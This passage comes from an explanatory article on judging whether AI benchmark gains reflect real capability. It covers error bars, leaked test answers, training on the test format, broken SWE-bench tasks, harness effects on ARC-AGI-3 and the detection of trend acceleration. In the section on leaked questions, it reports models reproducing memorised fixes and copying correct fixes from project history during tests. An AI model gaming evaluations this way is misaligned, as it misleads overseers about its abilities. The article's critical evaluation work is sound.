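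A recent Bayesian extension of the ECI gives each AI model four levels, which its makers interpret as fluid intelligence, scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic capabilities, and performance on older question-and-answer tests. It predicts left-out scores better than a one-dimensional version. But only 6% of the possible scores were available, and without further assumptions, repeated fits produced different sets of dimensions. The makers therefore added assumptions, including that each release in a model family probably improves on the last. This assumption is awkward when testing whether a new release improved at something.

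Factor methods also miss any ability that every model has to the same degree. The ADeLe Team, in an essay urging others to adopt its method, proposes starting from the tasks instead, using written scales to rate how much of each of 18 abilities a question requires. These abilities include reasoning, attention and knowledge of particular sciences. Researchers then measure how often a model succeeds at each level of demand and use the results to predict whether it will answer new questions correctly. For GPT-4o, these predictions had an AUC of 0.88 on new questions from familiar tasks and 0.85 on unfamiliar tasks.

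Such ratings could help explain a gain. Suppose a new model improves on a cybersecurity test mainly on questions that require difficult reasoning, and improves just as much on equally demanding questions about other subjects. Better reasoning is then a more likely explanation than progress specific to cybersecurity.

The ratings can also show that a benchmark's name is misleading. The team compared the abilities that the makers of 14 benchmarks claimed to test with those the questions require, and nine benchmarks got a validity score of 0%. However, this evidence comes from the method's own developers, and the 15 models they tested are much weaker than current ones. None of the 18 abilities is a cyber skill, so progress specific to cyber would appear only as successes that the profile did not predict.

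### A procedure for evaluators

Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether a new model has made progress specific to cybersecurity. The steps below combine the methods above, using invented numbers.

1. Before looking at the results, decide which benchmarks count as cyber and which claim to test. If the claim is only that the model is better at cyber, estimate its cyber level from the cyber tests and the general index together, and stop there.

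2. Choose at least two cyber benchmarks from different makers and a broad set of benchmarks from other domains. Run the old and new models on all of them with the same settings.

3. Collect scores for other models released at about the same time. If there are too few, use a longer period and adjust for date.

4. Predict the cyber scores from the other domains alone, without using any cyber benchmark. Start with a simple linear method and test it on developers whose models it hasn't seen. Try both one general index and several factors. With several factors, any progress that cyber shares with coding may count as predicted, so report which version you used.

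5. Compare the two residuals. Suppose the old model scored 48 when the prediction was 45, and the new one scored 61 when the prediction was 54. The gain is 13 points. The other domains predict 9 of them, which leaves 4.

6. Check how much this residual usually changes from one release to the next. If the standard deviation is 2.6 points, a change of 4 is larger than usual but not rare. Then discount it for measurement error. If specific progress has a variance of 4 and measurement error a variance of 3, specific progress accounts for four-sevenths of the residual, so the best estimate is 2.3 points.

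7. Repeat the calculation without each cyber benchmark in turn and with a different curve, and check whether answers could have leaked into the training data. If the result depends on one benchmark, report a gain on that benchmark only.

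## Score gains that come from the test rather than the capability

An evaluator who compares residuals carefully can still mistake a test-specific gain for progress. A model that has seen the answers to a cyber test will beat its predicted score, and so will a model with new cyber skills. A longer test of the same kind reduces random error, which comes from luck in the choice of questions or in the model's answers, but it doesn't reduce systematic error, which pushes scores in one direction.

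### How much of a three-point gain could be luck

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the general form of the standard error calculated earlier for Terminal-Bench-Science. For a model that answers a share *p* of *n* independent questions correctly, it is

√(p(1 − p) / n)

Suppose an old model answers 120 of 200 questions correctly and its successor answers 126, so the score rises from 60% to 63%. Each score has a standard error of about 3.4 points. If the two models had been tested on separate samples of 200 questions, the standard error of the difference would be 4.9 points, well above the 3-point gain.

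Because both models faced the same questions, the evaluator can use the paired standard error:

√(SE₁² + SE₂² − 2r × SE₁ × SE₂)

Here *r* is the correlation between the two models' results across questions. Questions that are hard for one model tend to be hard for the other, so some of the luck in the choice of questions cancels. If the successor solves 27 questions that the old model failed and fails 21 that the old model solved, the correlation is about 0.5 and the paired standard error is 3.5 points. The 95% interval for the gain still runs from −3.8 to 9.8 points. If the models were equally good, each of the 48 questions on which they differ would be equally likely to favor either model, and the successor would lead by six or more questions nearly one time in four.

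To detect a true 3-point gain four times out of five, with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm, an evaluator would need about 2,100 questions like these. Asking each question several times lowers that number because it averages out random variation in the model's answers. Miller calculates that 969 questions would be enough if all of that variation were removed. The paper's assumptions give 727, because a correlation of 0.5 halves the variance of the difference and Miller reduces it by only a third. With the corrected variance, collecting ten answers per question instead of one reduces the smallest gap that a 198-question test can reliably detect from about 13 points to about 7. Further repetition helps little, since it can't remove the variation that comes from which questions are on the test.

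Questions about the same passage aren't independent, and an evaluator who ignores this will underestimate the standard error. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, Miller found that allowing for the shared passages tripled the standard error, so the test is about as informative as 1,000 independent questions.

### Which benchmarks separate models reliably

A test is no use for ranking models that all get nearly the same score, even if it has thousands of questions. In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) compared 30 benchmarks in this respect. They define signal as the gap between the highest and lowest scores in a group of models, and noise as how much one model's score varies between its last few checkpoints, the copies saved during training. They divide both by the average score so that benchmarks with different scales are comparable.

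They tested these measures on models trained on 25 different collections of text. For each pair of collections, they checked whether small models ranked in the same order on a benchmark as models with a billion parameters. The ratio of signal to noise predicted how often the rankings agreed, with a correlation of 0.79 across benchmarks, but neither measure did so alone. HellaSwag, a common-sense test, had little noise but also little signal. ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions unrelated to ARC-AGI, had plenty of signal, but a billion-parameter model's accuracy on it varied by up to 1.7 points during its last 30 checkpoints. They also found that a subset with fewer than half of a benchmark's questions could predict rankings better than the full set.

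A benchmark with a good signal-to-noise ratio ranks models consistently, but not necessarily by ability. If some developers trained heavily for a benchmark and others didn't, the scores of the two groups' models would be far apart and stable, and the gap would count as signal.

### Leaked questions

The simplest systematic error occurs when a model was trained on the questions or answers. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a check for this in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 tasks from open-source projects that uses hidden tests to check each fix. GPT-5 questioned three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for up to 15 turns per task to find out what they had memorized. For some tasks, the models could reproduce the original fix or details of the task description word for word. Google's Gemini 3 Flash could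 do this given only the task's ID.

GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One required a parameter that the task description didn't mention, and the model's written reasoning referred to the software version that had introduced it. The audit doesn't estimate how many points the leaks added, but these 31 tasks are worth 6.2 points, slightly more than the best score had risen in the previous six months (from 74.9% to 80.9%). Leaks may not explain all 31, and they inflate a gain only if the new model has seen more than the old one, because the effect of tasks both had memorised would cancel out.

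Developers can search their training data for test questions. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) compared its 1,535 training tasks for command-line agents with 3,251 test items from 12 groups of benchmarks, looking for shared wording, near-copies and similar meaning. Checking for similar meaning is important because a paraphrased question escapes a search for matching text, as *BAITBENCH* (2026) points out. Outsiders usually can't run these checks, since most developers keep their training data secret.

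A model can also find the answers during the test. Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-Bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench Verified, from its Coding Agent Index in June 2026. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that some models had copied the correct fix from the project's stored history. After Artificial Analysis replaced the benchmark, the index score for GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's Codex tool rose from 65 to 76, which put it ahead of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8.

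### Practice for the format

A developer can also raise scores without any leak, by training a model on questions similar to those in the test. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, measured this effect in 56 open models with up to 70 billion parameters. For the same amount of training computation, models trained after November 2023 beat older ones by 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K. The researchers then trained every model further on the same practice material: about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other tests for MMLU, and 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. The newer models' lead shrank to about half a point on each benchmark, too little to distinguish from zero.

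When only older models received practice, they beat their unpractised versions by 9 points on MMLU and 22 on GSM8K. These gains are close to the newer models' lead, so practice alone could have produced that lead.

Changing the format gives further evidence. MMLU normally lists four options and asks the model to pick one. In a "cloze" version, the model sees only the question, and the evaluator takes whichever option the model considers the most likely continuation. The newer models' lead, in points, depended almost entirely on whether they saw the options:

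| Benchmark | Options listed | Cloze version | Options listed, after equal practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 6.8 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| ARC Challenge | 12.0 | 0.1 | 1.4 |
| HellaSwag | 11.4 | 1.2 | 0.9 |

Newer models had mostly become better at multiple choice and didn't necessarily know more. After older and newer models had equal practice, the improvement in the best scores for a given amount of computing power was only a fifth to a sixth of what it had seemed. Newer models could still have been better overall, since many of them used more computing power than their predecessors. The study predates today's much stronger models, so its figures can't be applied directly to a release in 2026.

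### Publishing the best of several versions

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found that Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by users' votes, let a few companies test several versions of a model privately and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 versions before it released Llama 4.

If 27 versions are equally good and each rating has a standard error of 4 points, the highest rating will be about 8 points too high on average, from luck alone. If the versions differ in quality, it makes sense to release the highest-rated one, but its rating is still likely to be too high. A fresh round of votes on the chosen version would remove this bias.

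Companies with access to Arena's data can also train on it. *The Leaderboard Illusion* estimates that even limited extra data could more than double a model's score on ArenaHard, a test built from the same kind of questions. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) warns that models can overfit to the formats and subjects popular on the site.

### Faulty questions

OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified also examined 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and 82 of the tasks (59.4%) had serious flaws, often because the hidden tests required a detail, such as a particular function name, that the task description didn't mention. These 82 tasks make up 16% of the benchmark, so a model that solved every other task and none of these would score about 84%. The best models already scored 81%, which left little room for genuine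 gains. A model that has memorized the original fix can also supply the missing function name, so leaked answers can raise scores on the flawed tasks.

OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead. It withdrew that recommendation in July 2026, in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. The best score on SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks, and AI agents and a researcher reviewed them and found 200 broken. Human engineers counted 249 broken tasks.

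If no model could pass a broken task, the top score could not exceed 73% on the first count or 66% on the second, which was the engineers'. The best model scored above both limits, so it must have passed at least 56 broken tasks on the first count or 105 on the second. The engineers named lenient tests, which accept incomplete fixes, as the main fault in only 9.4% of the benchmark, or about 69 tasks. Even if the model passed all of those, it must have passed at least 36 others on the engineers' count, despite faults that should mostly have made them harder, perhaps by guessing well or by copying the fix.

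Even so, broken tasks can't account for the whole 57-point rise. Going from failing all 249 to passing them all would add 34 points, so at least 23 points must have come from sound tasks.

OpenAI had an interest in the outcome of its audit of SWE-Bench Pro, because GPT-5.5 in Codex had scored 31 on that benchmark in Artificial Analysis's index, against 64 to 84 on the other tests. But Artificial Analysis had dropped SWE-Bench Pro before OpenAI published the audit, and Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* labels the older SWE-bench Verified benchmark "Flawed".

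In *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, Ganhotra (2026) calls for every leaderboard to publish its audit results and leakage checks, along with a second score on any cleaner subset of tasks. The second score would especially help in judging gains, because a gain that disappears on the cleaner subset probably came from the faulty tasks.

### Changed test software

A score also depends on the harness, the software that gives a model its tasks and manages what it can remember. Epoch AI significantly upgraded its harness for SWE-bench Verified in February 2026, so a gain between scores from before and after that date may come partly from the upgrade.

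A more dramatic example is ARC-AGI-3, which puts a model into simple games without explaining the rules and scores how efficiently it solves them compared with people. On GPT-6 Astra's launch day in September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported results from two harnesses on the same games. The standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. The "Provider Adapter" also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long histories, using features OpenAI designed for it.

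| Astra's reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra scored higher with the adapter and no reasoning effort than with the standard harness at maximum effort. The 99.9% run also cost less, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000 for the 62.7% run.

OpenAI cited the 99.9% in its launch announcement. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that many readers then saw it compared with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the standard harness. TNW admits that its own launch coverage made this mistake. The mismatched comparison gives a gain of 92 points, but the gain is 55 points when both scores come from the standard harness.

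Sol's scores depend heavily on the harness. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that retaining the model's reasoning and condensing its history raised Sol from 13.3% to 38.3% on the public games. Zeng, Wang and colleagues then reported 95% for Sol in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, using a harness that has the model write each game's rules as a program. When a game scored below 80, they reran it at a higher effort and kept the better result, which favours high scores, and ARC Prize has not verified the figure. But retries alone are unlikely to explain a rise that large.

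Astra's improvement still looks real. It was 55 points on the standard harness. Astra's adapter score is also more than 60 points above Sol's 38.3% with similar memory settings, though that comparison mixes different games and software. OpenAI argues that evaluators should use the same settings as its customers, which makes sense for someone choosing a product, but an evaluator measuring a gain needs to use the same harness for both models. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* now labels the two conditions separately.

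### Why averaging doesn't remove shared errors

As the example with ten benchmarks showed, averaging reduces independent errors but does little about errors that the benchmarks share. Preparing a model for all the popular tests can cause a shared error.

Suppose an index averages forty popular benchmarks with 200 questions each, and a developer's preparation adds 3 points to every benchmark without improving what the model can do outside the tests. On a single benchmark, a 3-point gain could easily be luck, as in the earlier example. Averaging all forty cuts the standard error from 3.5 points to about 0.55, so the 95% interval for the index gain runs from 1.9 to 4.1. The evaluator can be confident that the index has risen but can't tell from the average why it rose.

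A fitted index has the same problem. If test preparation raises all the scores in the pattern that real general progress would produce, the fit will give the model a higher capability estimate and leave its residuals near zero. Methods that separate general from specific gains will then classify the gains from preparation as general progress. If the developer prepared mainly for coding tests, these methods would classify the gains as progress specific to coding.

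Scores can rise this way without anyone trying to cheat. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues note that the developers of Gemma and Llama 3 chose their training data mix partly by checking which mixes did well on benchmarks. Developers who do this will tend to favour data that resembles the popular tests, even if it contains none of their questions. A benchmark that nobody had prepared for might reveal the effect, but adding other popular benchmarks to the index would not.

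### When preparation teaches a real skill

Score gains from preparation can reflect real improvement. A model that has practised on thousands of command-line tasks may simply be better at using a command line, and its users will benefit. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues regard training on the test task as acceptable, or at least unavoidable. They compare it to the 1968 Mexico City Olympics, where runners who had trained at altitude were better prepared. The organisers did not ban altitude training afterwards, and it became common practice. Giving every model the same practice before a test is similarly meant to make the comparison fair.

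Whether a gain counts as test-specific depends on what the benchmark is used to measure. If MMLU is used to measure knowledge, a gain from learning to handle multiple-choice questions is test-specific, but the same gain is a real improvement for a company that wants a model to take multiple-choice exams.

Giving models equal practice can't always show whether a score gain came from the test or the capability. The 600,000 mathematics problems used to adjust GSM8K may have taught the older models some mathematics as well as the format. If so, the loss of the newer models' lead shows that practice could close the gap with little training, but not that their advantage was useless. The evidence that the lead came from the test is stronger for MMLU, because the lead also vanished when the researchers changed the format and gave no extra training.

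Evaluators can learn more by changing the questions and the format separately:

| Test | Gain from leaked answers | Gain from practising the format | Gain in the underlying skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| New questions, same format | Disappears | Remains | Remains |
| Same questions, new format | May remain | Disappears | Remains |
| New questions, new format | Disappears | Disappears | Remains |

A private test set keeps the questions out of training data, and OpenAI recommends that developers invest in privately written benchmarks. However, developers can still train a model on questions in the same format. *BAITBENCH* also lists repeated testing on the same hidden questions as a way for information about them to reach a model, because developers can keep whatever changes raise the score.

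A lower score on private questions doesn't prove that the public ones leaked. On the standard ARC-AGI-3 harness, Sol scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the semi-private ones. Developers may have tuned their models to the public games, or those games may be easier. An evaluator could test a model trained before the public games appeared on both sets. If that model shows a similar gap, the games probably differ in difficulty.

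Comparing gains on old and new questions also takes a lot of data. Suppose a model gains 8 points on 200 old questions and 5 points on 200 new ones of similar difficulty. The extra 3 points on the old questions might come from a leak. But each gain has a standard error of about 3.5 points, and because the two sets contain different questions, the difference between the gains has a standard error of 4.9. To detect a 3-point difference reliably, the evaluator would need about 4,200 questions in each set.

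## Reading a faster trend as evidence of acceleration

The errors that distort a comparison between two models can also distort a trend across dozens. People who claim that AI progress has accelerated usually mean that such a trend has recently become steeper. To judge the claim, we need to know how they identify the change in slope and how often the same method finds one by chance.

### Finding a bend

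The usual method fits two straight lines that meet at an unknown date *τ*:

y = a + b × t + c × max(0, t − τ)

Here *y* is the best index score so far and *t* is time in years. The last term is zero before *τ*, so the index rises by *b* points a year until then and by *b + c* afterward. A computer tries many dates for *τ*, finds the best-fitting lines for each and keeps the date with the smallest total squared error. The slope ratio, (*b + c*)/*b*, is the recent rate divided by the earlier one.

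Epoch AI applied this method to the ECI. It took 149 models released between December 2021 and December 2025, kept the 17 results that set a new record, and tried 5,000 dates for the bend. The best fit was 8 April 2024. The record rose by 8.3 points per year before that date and 15.5 points per year after it, a slope ratio of 1.85.

Epoch AI then resampled the models at random and repeated the fit many times. The middle 90% of the slope ratios ran from 1.3 to 3.1, and the date of the bend ranged from March 2023 to August 2024. The data therefore support a speed-up more strongly than any particular size or date for it.

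A bent line always fits at least as well as a straight one, so Epoch AI compared them using a score that penalises extra parameters. The bent line still scored better, with a Bayes factor of 5.7, meaning that the data were nearly six times as likely under the bent line as under the straight one. That figure probably overstates the evidence for a bend, because the penalty treats the date of the bend as one ordinary parameter, but a search over thousands of dates gives the bent line many chances to fit noise.

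This comparison tested the two-line fit only against a single straight line. Suppose an index's pace climbs smoothly from 6 to 18 points a year over four years. The best-fitting pair of lines would have slopes of about 9 and 15, a ratio of 1.7. Progress has accelerated in this example, but gradually, so no single event would explain the "break" between the lines.

### How often the alarm is false

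Ho and colleagues tested a similar method on simulated data, so they could check its results against a known acceleration. They generated hundreds of models whose progress sped up at a chosen date and 30 benchmarks whose difficulty rose steadily, then scored each model on a random quarter of the benchmarks. They estimated the models' capabilities from the scores alone, fitted two lines to the record-setting models, and counted an acceleration as detected if the ratio of the slopes passed a threshold.

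When all models accelerated and noise was moderate, the method detected a doubling of pace within two to three months. Noise had the largest effect on detection time. Raising it from half the baseline level to four times that level made detection take 4.1 times as long on average. The size of the acceleration made little difference.

This speed comes with a high rate of false alarms. When the invented data contained no acceleration, the method falsely detected one 38% of the time on average, with the rate ranging from 14% to 54% depending on the noise and the period observed. Ho and colleagues therefore recommend using it to flag cases for further investigation.

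Suppose an analyst initially thinks there is a 20% chance that the pace has doubled, and the method detects 90% of real doublings. The paper doesn't give a detection rate, so the 90% is an assumption. In 100 such situations, 20 would contain a real doubling, and the method would catch 18 of them. It would also raise about 30 false alarms in the other 80. Since 18 of the 48 alarms would be correct, an alarm should raise the analyst's estimate from 20% to 37%. With the lowest false-alarm rate, 14%, the estimate would rise to 62%, and with the highest it would rise to 29%. To reach 80% after one alarm, the analyst would need a method with a false-alarm rate below 6%.

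On real data, Ho and colleagues found that the trend steepened in April 2024, from 0.352 to 0.689 capability units a year, a slope ratio of 1.95. When they added the sparse data from before 2023, the ratio fell to about 1.7 and the date of the change moved to mid-2024.

A ratio of 1.95 is just below the threshold of 2, so the method raised no alarm. By the same arithmetic, that should cut the analyst's belief from 20% to 4%. But a difference of 0.05 in the ratio shouldn't decide whether the belief is 4% or 37%. A better calculation would compare how often ratios close to 1.95 turn up with and without a real doubling. If such ratios were twice as common with a doubling, the belief would rise to 33%. The published results don't include those frequencies, so we can't use the simulations to work out how strong the evidence from 2024 is.

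### Four measures of progress

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) took a different approach that allowed for gradual curves. It examined four measures: the ECI, METR's 50% time horizon on a logarithmic scale, an index built from mathematics benchmarks, and an index built from the second version of WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks. For each measure it fitted eight kinds of trend, from a single straight line to a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date. It fitted each trend to the earlier models only, checked its predictions for the next six months, then added one more observation and repeated the test. Because the test scores only these predictions, a flexible curve gains no advantage merely by fitting the earlier data closely.

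The ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index all showed strong evidence of acceleration compared with a single straight line from 2023 onward. The best description across the three used one line for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and another for all other models. The line for reasoning models started higher and was two to three times as steep. Several smooth curves also predicted well, so Epoch AI couldn't determine a precise growth rate.

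The higher starting point matters because a jump can look like a faster trend. If an index rises by 8 points a year and also gains 6 points all at once, its average yearly gain is 14 points over the following year, 11 over two years and 9.5 over four. An analyst who fits two lines that must meet soon after the jump may report a large slope ratio, which will shrink as more models appear. Anthropic's slope ratio of about 1.9 is ambiguous in the same way. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi grants that Anthropic's public models alone could show only a jump.

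WeirdML showed no acceleration. Its tasks allow a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that developers haven't focused their recent training on work under such tight limits. But the data cover only about a year before reasoning models appeared, so the test could easily have missed an acceleration.

Epoch AI cautions that the three accelerating measures concentrate on programming and mathematics. Developers have deliberately worked on improving models in both fields. Computers can also check the answers, which makes both fields well suited to reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for correct results. AI progress may not have sped up as much on work that is harder to check.

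### When indices bend together

Agreement between two measures is stronger evidence of acceleration when their errors are independent. Using the same two-line method, Epoch AI found a 40% acceleration in METR's time horizons in October 2024, six months after the bend in the ECI. If two indices each had the 38% false-alarm rate and their errors were independent, a second alarm would raise the analyst's belief from 37% to 58%, but it would add nothing if both had the same errors.

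The real measures track many of the same models, and three of the benchmarks in Epoch AI's mathematics index also feed the ECI. Most of their tests have answers that a computer can score. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that this biases benchmarks towards clear-cut tasks and away from messy real work. If training on checkable problems improved models much more at such problems than at anything else, the trends in all these indices would steepen together, and someone who took them to represent work in general would overestimate the acceleration.

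Naam points to OpenAI's data on its own staff's use of AI, in which the length of task that models complete 80% of the time grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than forecasts based on METR's chart implied. This is a good reason not to convert benchmark trends directly into months of useful work. It is weaker evidence about the bend in 2024, because the data cover only four months at one company and the comparison is with forecasts, not with the company's earlier pace.

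Ho and colleagues looked for a narrower kind of artefact by comparing benchmarks on which major developers had reported scores with benchmarks on which no developer had. They used only benchmarks created since 2024. Models' estimated capabilities were 0.12 units higher on the reported set, a difference that could well be chance. Even if the difference is real and arose entirely after April 2024, it would explain only about a quarter of the extra progress that the steeper line implies by the release of GPT-5. But the comparison can't detect a bias common to both sets, such as a preference for questions with short, checkable answers.

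WeirdML provides a little evidence that automatic scoring alone doesn't make an index accelerate, since a computer scores it too. More plausibly, developers trained models for certain kinds of checkable work, and the models actually improved at it. That would be a real acceleration limited to those kinds of work.

Some artefacts come from changes to a single index. When METR (2026) enlarged its task suite and changed its testing software, the doubling time for models released since 2023 fell from 165 to 131 days. The models were the same, but estimates for two versions of GPT-4 dropped by 35% and 57% while the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, which made the trend steeper. The new suite may well be more accurate, but an analyst who joined old results to new ones would see an acceleration that came partly from the change in tests.

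Progress may also look faster if developers start to publish small upgrades more often, because a chart of record-setting models will then fill up with recent points. Epoch AI checked for this by estimating the frontier for every day between releases, and its broad conclusions held.

### Can a steady index hide a fast domain?

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tracks cyber skills separately. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports the length of task that models complete 80% of the time, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens (the pieces of text a model processes) per task. In November 2025, AISI estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026, every 4.7 months, based on models since late 2024. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than either trend predicted, and AISI couldn't tell whether they were exceptions or the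 start of a faster trend.

Meanwhile the ECI has risen by about 14 to 16 points a year since 2024. A steady number of points sounds much slower than repeated doubling, but the difference comes from the scales. Steady doubling is a straight line on a logarithmic scale. Epoch AI's early rule of thumb, 5 ECI points to a doubling of METR's 50% time horizon, puts the trends in roughly the same unit:

| Measure | Reported trend | Doublings a year |
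|---|---|---|
| ECI, converted by the rule of thumb | 14 to 16 points a year | 2.8 to 3.2 |
| METR's software tasks, 80% success | Every 4.2 months | 2.9 |
| AISI's cyber tasks, February 2026 | Every 4.7 months | 2.6 |
| AISI's cyber tasks, November 2025 | Every 8 months | 1.5 |

On this comparison, the February cyber trend was no faster than general progress. The METR figure is AISI's own estimate from METR's data and leaves out Mythos Preview. When AISI dropped one model at a time from its cyber data, the doubling time ranged from 4.1 to 5.0 months, so the gap between cyber and software could easily be noise. METR's suite also contains some cyber tasks, so it is an imperfect control.

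The shift from eight months to 4.7 is better evidence that something changed within cyber, but AISI had few models, and even fewer for the earlier estimate. The results for the two surprising models also don't show whether the change was specific to cyber. Adding Mythos Preview to METR's software data shortens the doubling time there only slightly, from 4.2 to 4.0 months, but this is only weak evidence that the model's cyber gain was larger, because both suites were close to their limits by then and couldn't measure it well.

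The ECI couldn't have settled the question either, because cyber skills barely affect it. Only one benchmark in Ho and colleagues' list, Cybench, tested cyber skills, and most models scored near the bottom of its range. If each of the 38 benchmarks in their fit counted equally and cyber progress alone doubled from 15 to 30 points a year, the index would rise only 0.4 points a year faster. Epoch AI's 90% interval for the recent pace, 13 to 18 points a year, is far wider than that. The index can therefore rise steadily while progress in one domain is very fast or has stalled.

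A different mix of benchmarks can't explain why two estimates of Claude Mythos Preview's progress disagreed, because both used the same scores. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd notes that outside estimates put the model roughly on the ECI's trend, while Anthropic's index showed about six months of progress in two months. Todd's best guess was that Anthropic's index contained more coding and agentic tasks, but according to Todd's footnote, the outside estimate came from rescaling Anthropic's figures.

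The difference in baselines is a more likely explanation. One chart compared Mythos Preview with the best models from all companies, and the other compared it with Anthropic's earlier models. Todd mentions that Anthropic had been behind on the ECI. A company that catches up will improve faster than its own past trend, even if the frontier keeps advancing at its usual pace.

### Time horizons in other domains

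METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) compared the pace of progress across a wider range of work than the software and research tasks in METR's own suite. It took nine existing benchmarks and estimated how long people need for each task. Where it had scores for individual tasks or difficulty levels, it fitted a curve relating a model's success rate to task length. Where it had only an overall score, it used the steepness of the curve from METR's own suite.

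Models had 50% time horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes or more on benchmarks of software, competition mathematics and science questions, and these horizons were doubling every two to six months. On tests of operating a computer through its screen or a web browser, horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter but growing at a similar rate. That gap is five to seven doublings, so with a doubling every four months, computer use was about two years behind. The time horizon of Tesla's self-driving software grew much more slowly, doubling about every 20 months. METR found no domain in which progress was clearly slowing.

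Most domains grew at similar rates, as we would expect if general progress drove them all, but the self-driving result shows that a domain can improve at a different rate. That result came from a different method and one company's data, so the exact ratio between its growth rate and the others means little.

METR acknowledges that its sample could also be biased towards fast-moving domains, because people tend to build benchmarks for skills that models are about to acquire, and automatic scoring makes those skills easier to train. Many of the tasks lack measured human times, so METR assumed them, and the estimated trends are fairly sensitive to those assumptions.

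METR's shortcut for estimating time horizons from overall scores can make a trend look faster than it is. The shortcut uses the relationship between success and task length found in METR's own suite, but that relationship is steeper on LiveCodeBench, a set of competitive programming problems. As a result, the shortcut converted one model's high score into a much longer time horizon than the detailed data supported, and the estimated growth rate was too high.

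In some domains, task length hardly predicts difficulty. Gemini 1.5 Pro correctly answered 81.7% of questions about videos shorter than two minutes and 67.4% of questions about videos of 30 to 60 minutes. Extending that slow decline would give a time horizon of more than 1,000 minutes, which is a poor measure of what the model can do. METR advises reporting the plain score in such cases.

### Where the task suites run out

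The newest models matter most for detecting a recent acceleration, but they are also the hardest to measure. A 50% time horizon is most reliable when the suite contains tasks that the model usually completes and longer ones that it usually fails. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* has warned since May 2026 that estimates above 16 hours are unreliable with the suite METR was then using. In AISI's cyber suite, the longest task takes an expert 12 hours, and only six tasks take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview completed all six every time. Its estimated time horizon therefore depends heavily on the assumed shape of the curve for tasks longer than those it was tested on.

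AISI's limit of 2.5 million tokens keeps success rates low enough to compare models, but the results understate what the models can do. Without the limit, models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a time horizon. In separate tests on simulated company networks, AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens, and recent models gained the most from the extra tokens. The token limit could therefore affect the trend in measured time horizons as well as their length.

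Even well below the ceiling, one model's estimate can be too imprecise to show a change of pace. In the METR data that Epoch AI used, Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 289 minutes, with an interval from 109 to 1,225. The upper end is about 11 times the lower end, or three and a half doublings, which is about 14 months of progress at one doubling every four months.

The time horizons may also overstate how well models would do on real work. METR's contractors are skilled but new to each task, so they probably take longer than someone who already knows the project. The tasks are self-contained, with clear criteria for success, and METR found that models did worse on messier ones. Stretching every time horizon by the same factor would not change the doubling time, so these differences would distort the trend only if the factor changed as tasks got longer or models improved.

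*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) updated METR's evaluations. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the new suite has much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, citing The Information, reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length is doubling every 3.6 months. The earlier figure was about four months. This difference is too small to be evidence of acceleration, because the previous revision of the suite alone changed the doubling time by more.

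The open-ended tasks are a first test of work that a computer can't easily score. Newsroom America reports that models had to design new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful, and that models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results show that models are weaker at tasks that require judgment, but they don't measure how quickly models are improving at them. In METR's earlier comparison, models were far worse at computer use than at software but improved at a similar rate in both. To learn whether judgment is improving at the same pace as coding, METR would have to give the same open-ended tasks to several generations of models, with graders who don't know which generation produced each answer.

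## How developers use aggregate scores in risk decisions

A developer's safety rules can require it to judge a change in a trend's slope soon after the change appears. Anthropic had to do this in April 2026 for Claude Mythos Preview. The company's Responsible Scaling Policy, its published rules on catastrophic risks, includes a threshold for automated AI research. A model crosses this threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if AI dramatically speeds up progress, to roughly two years' worth in one.

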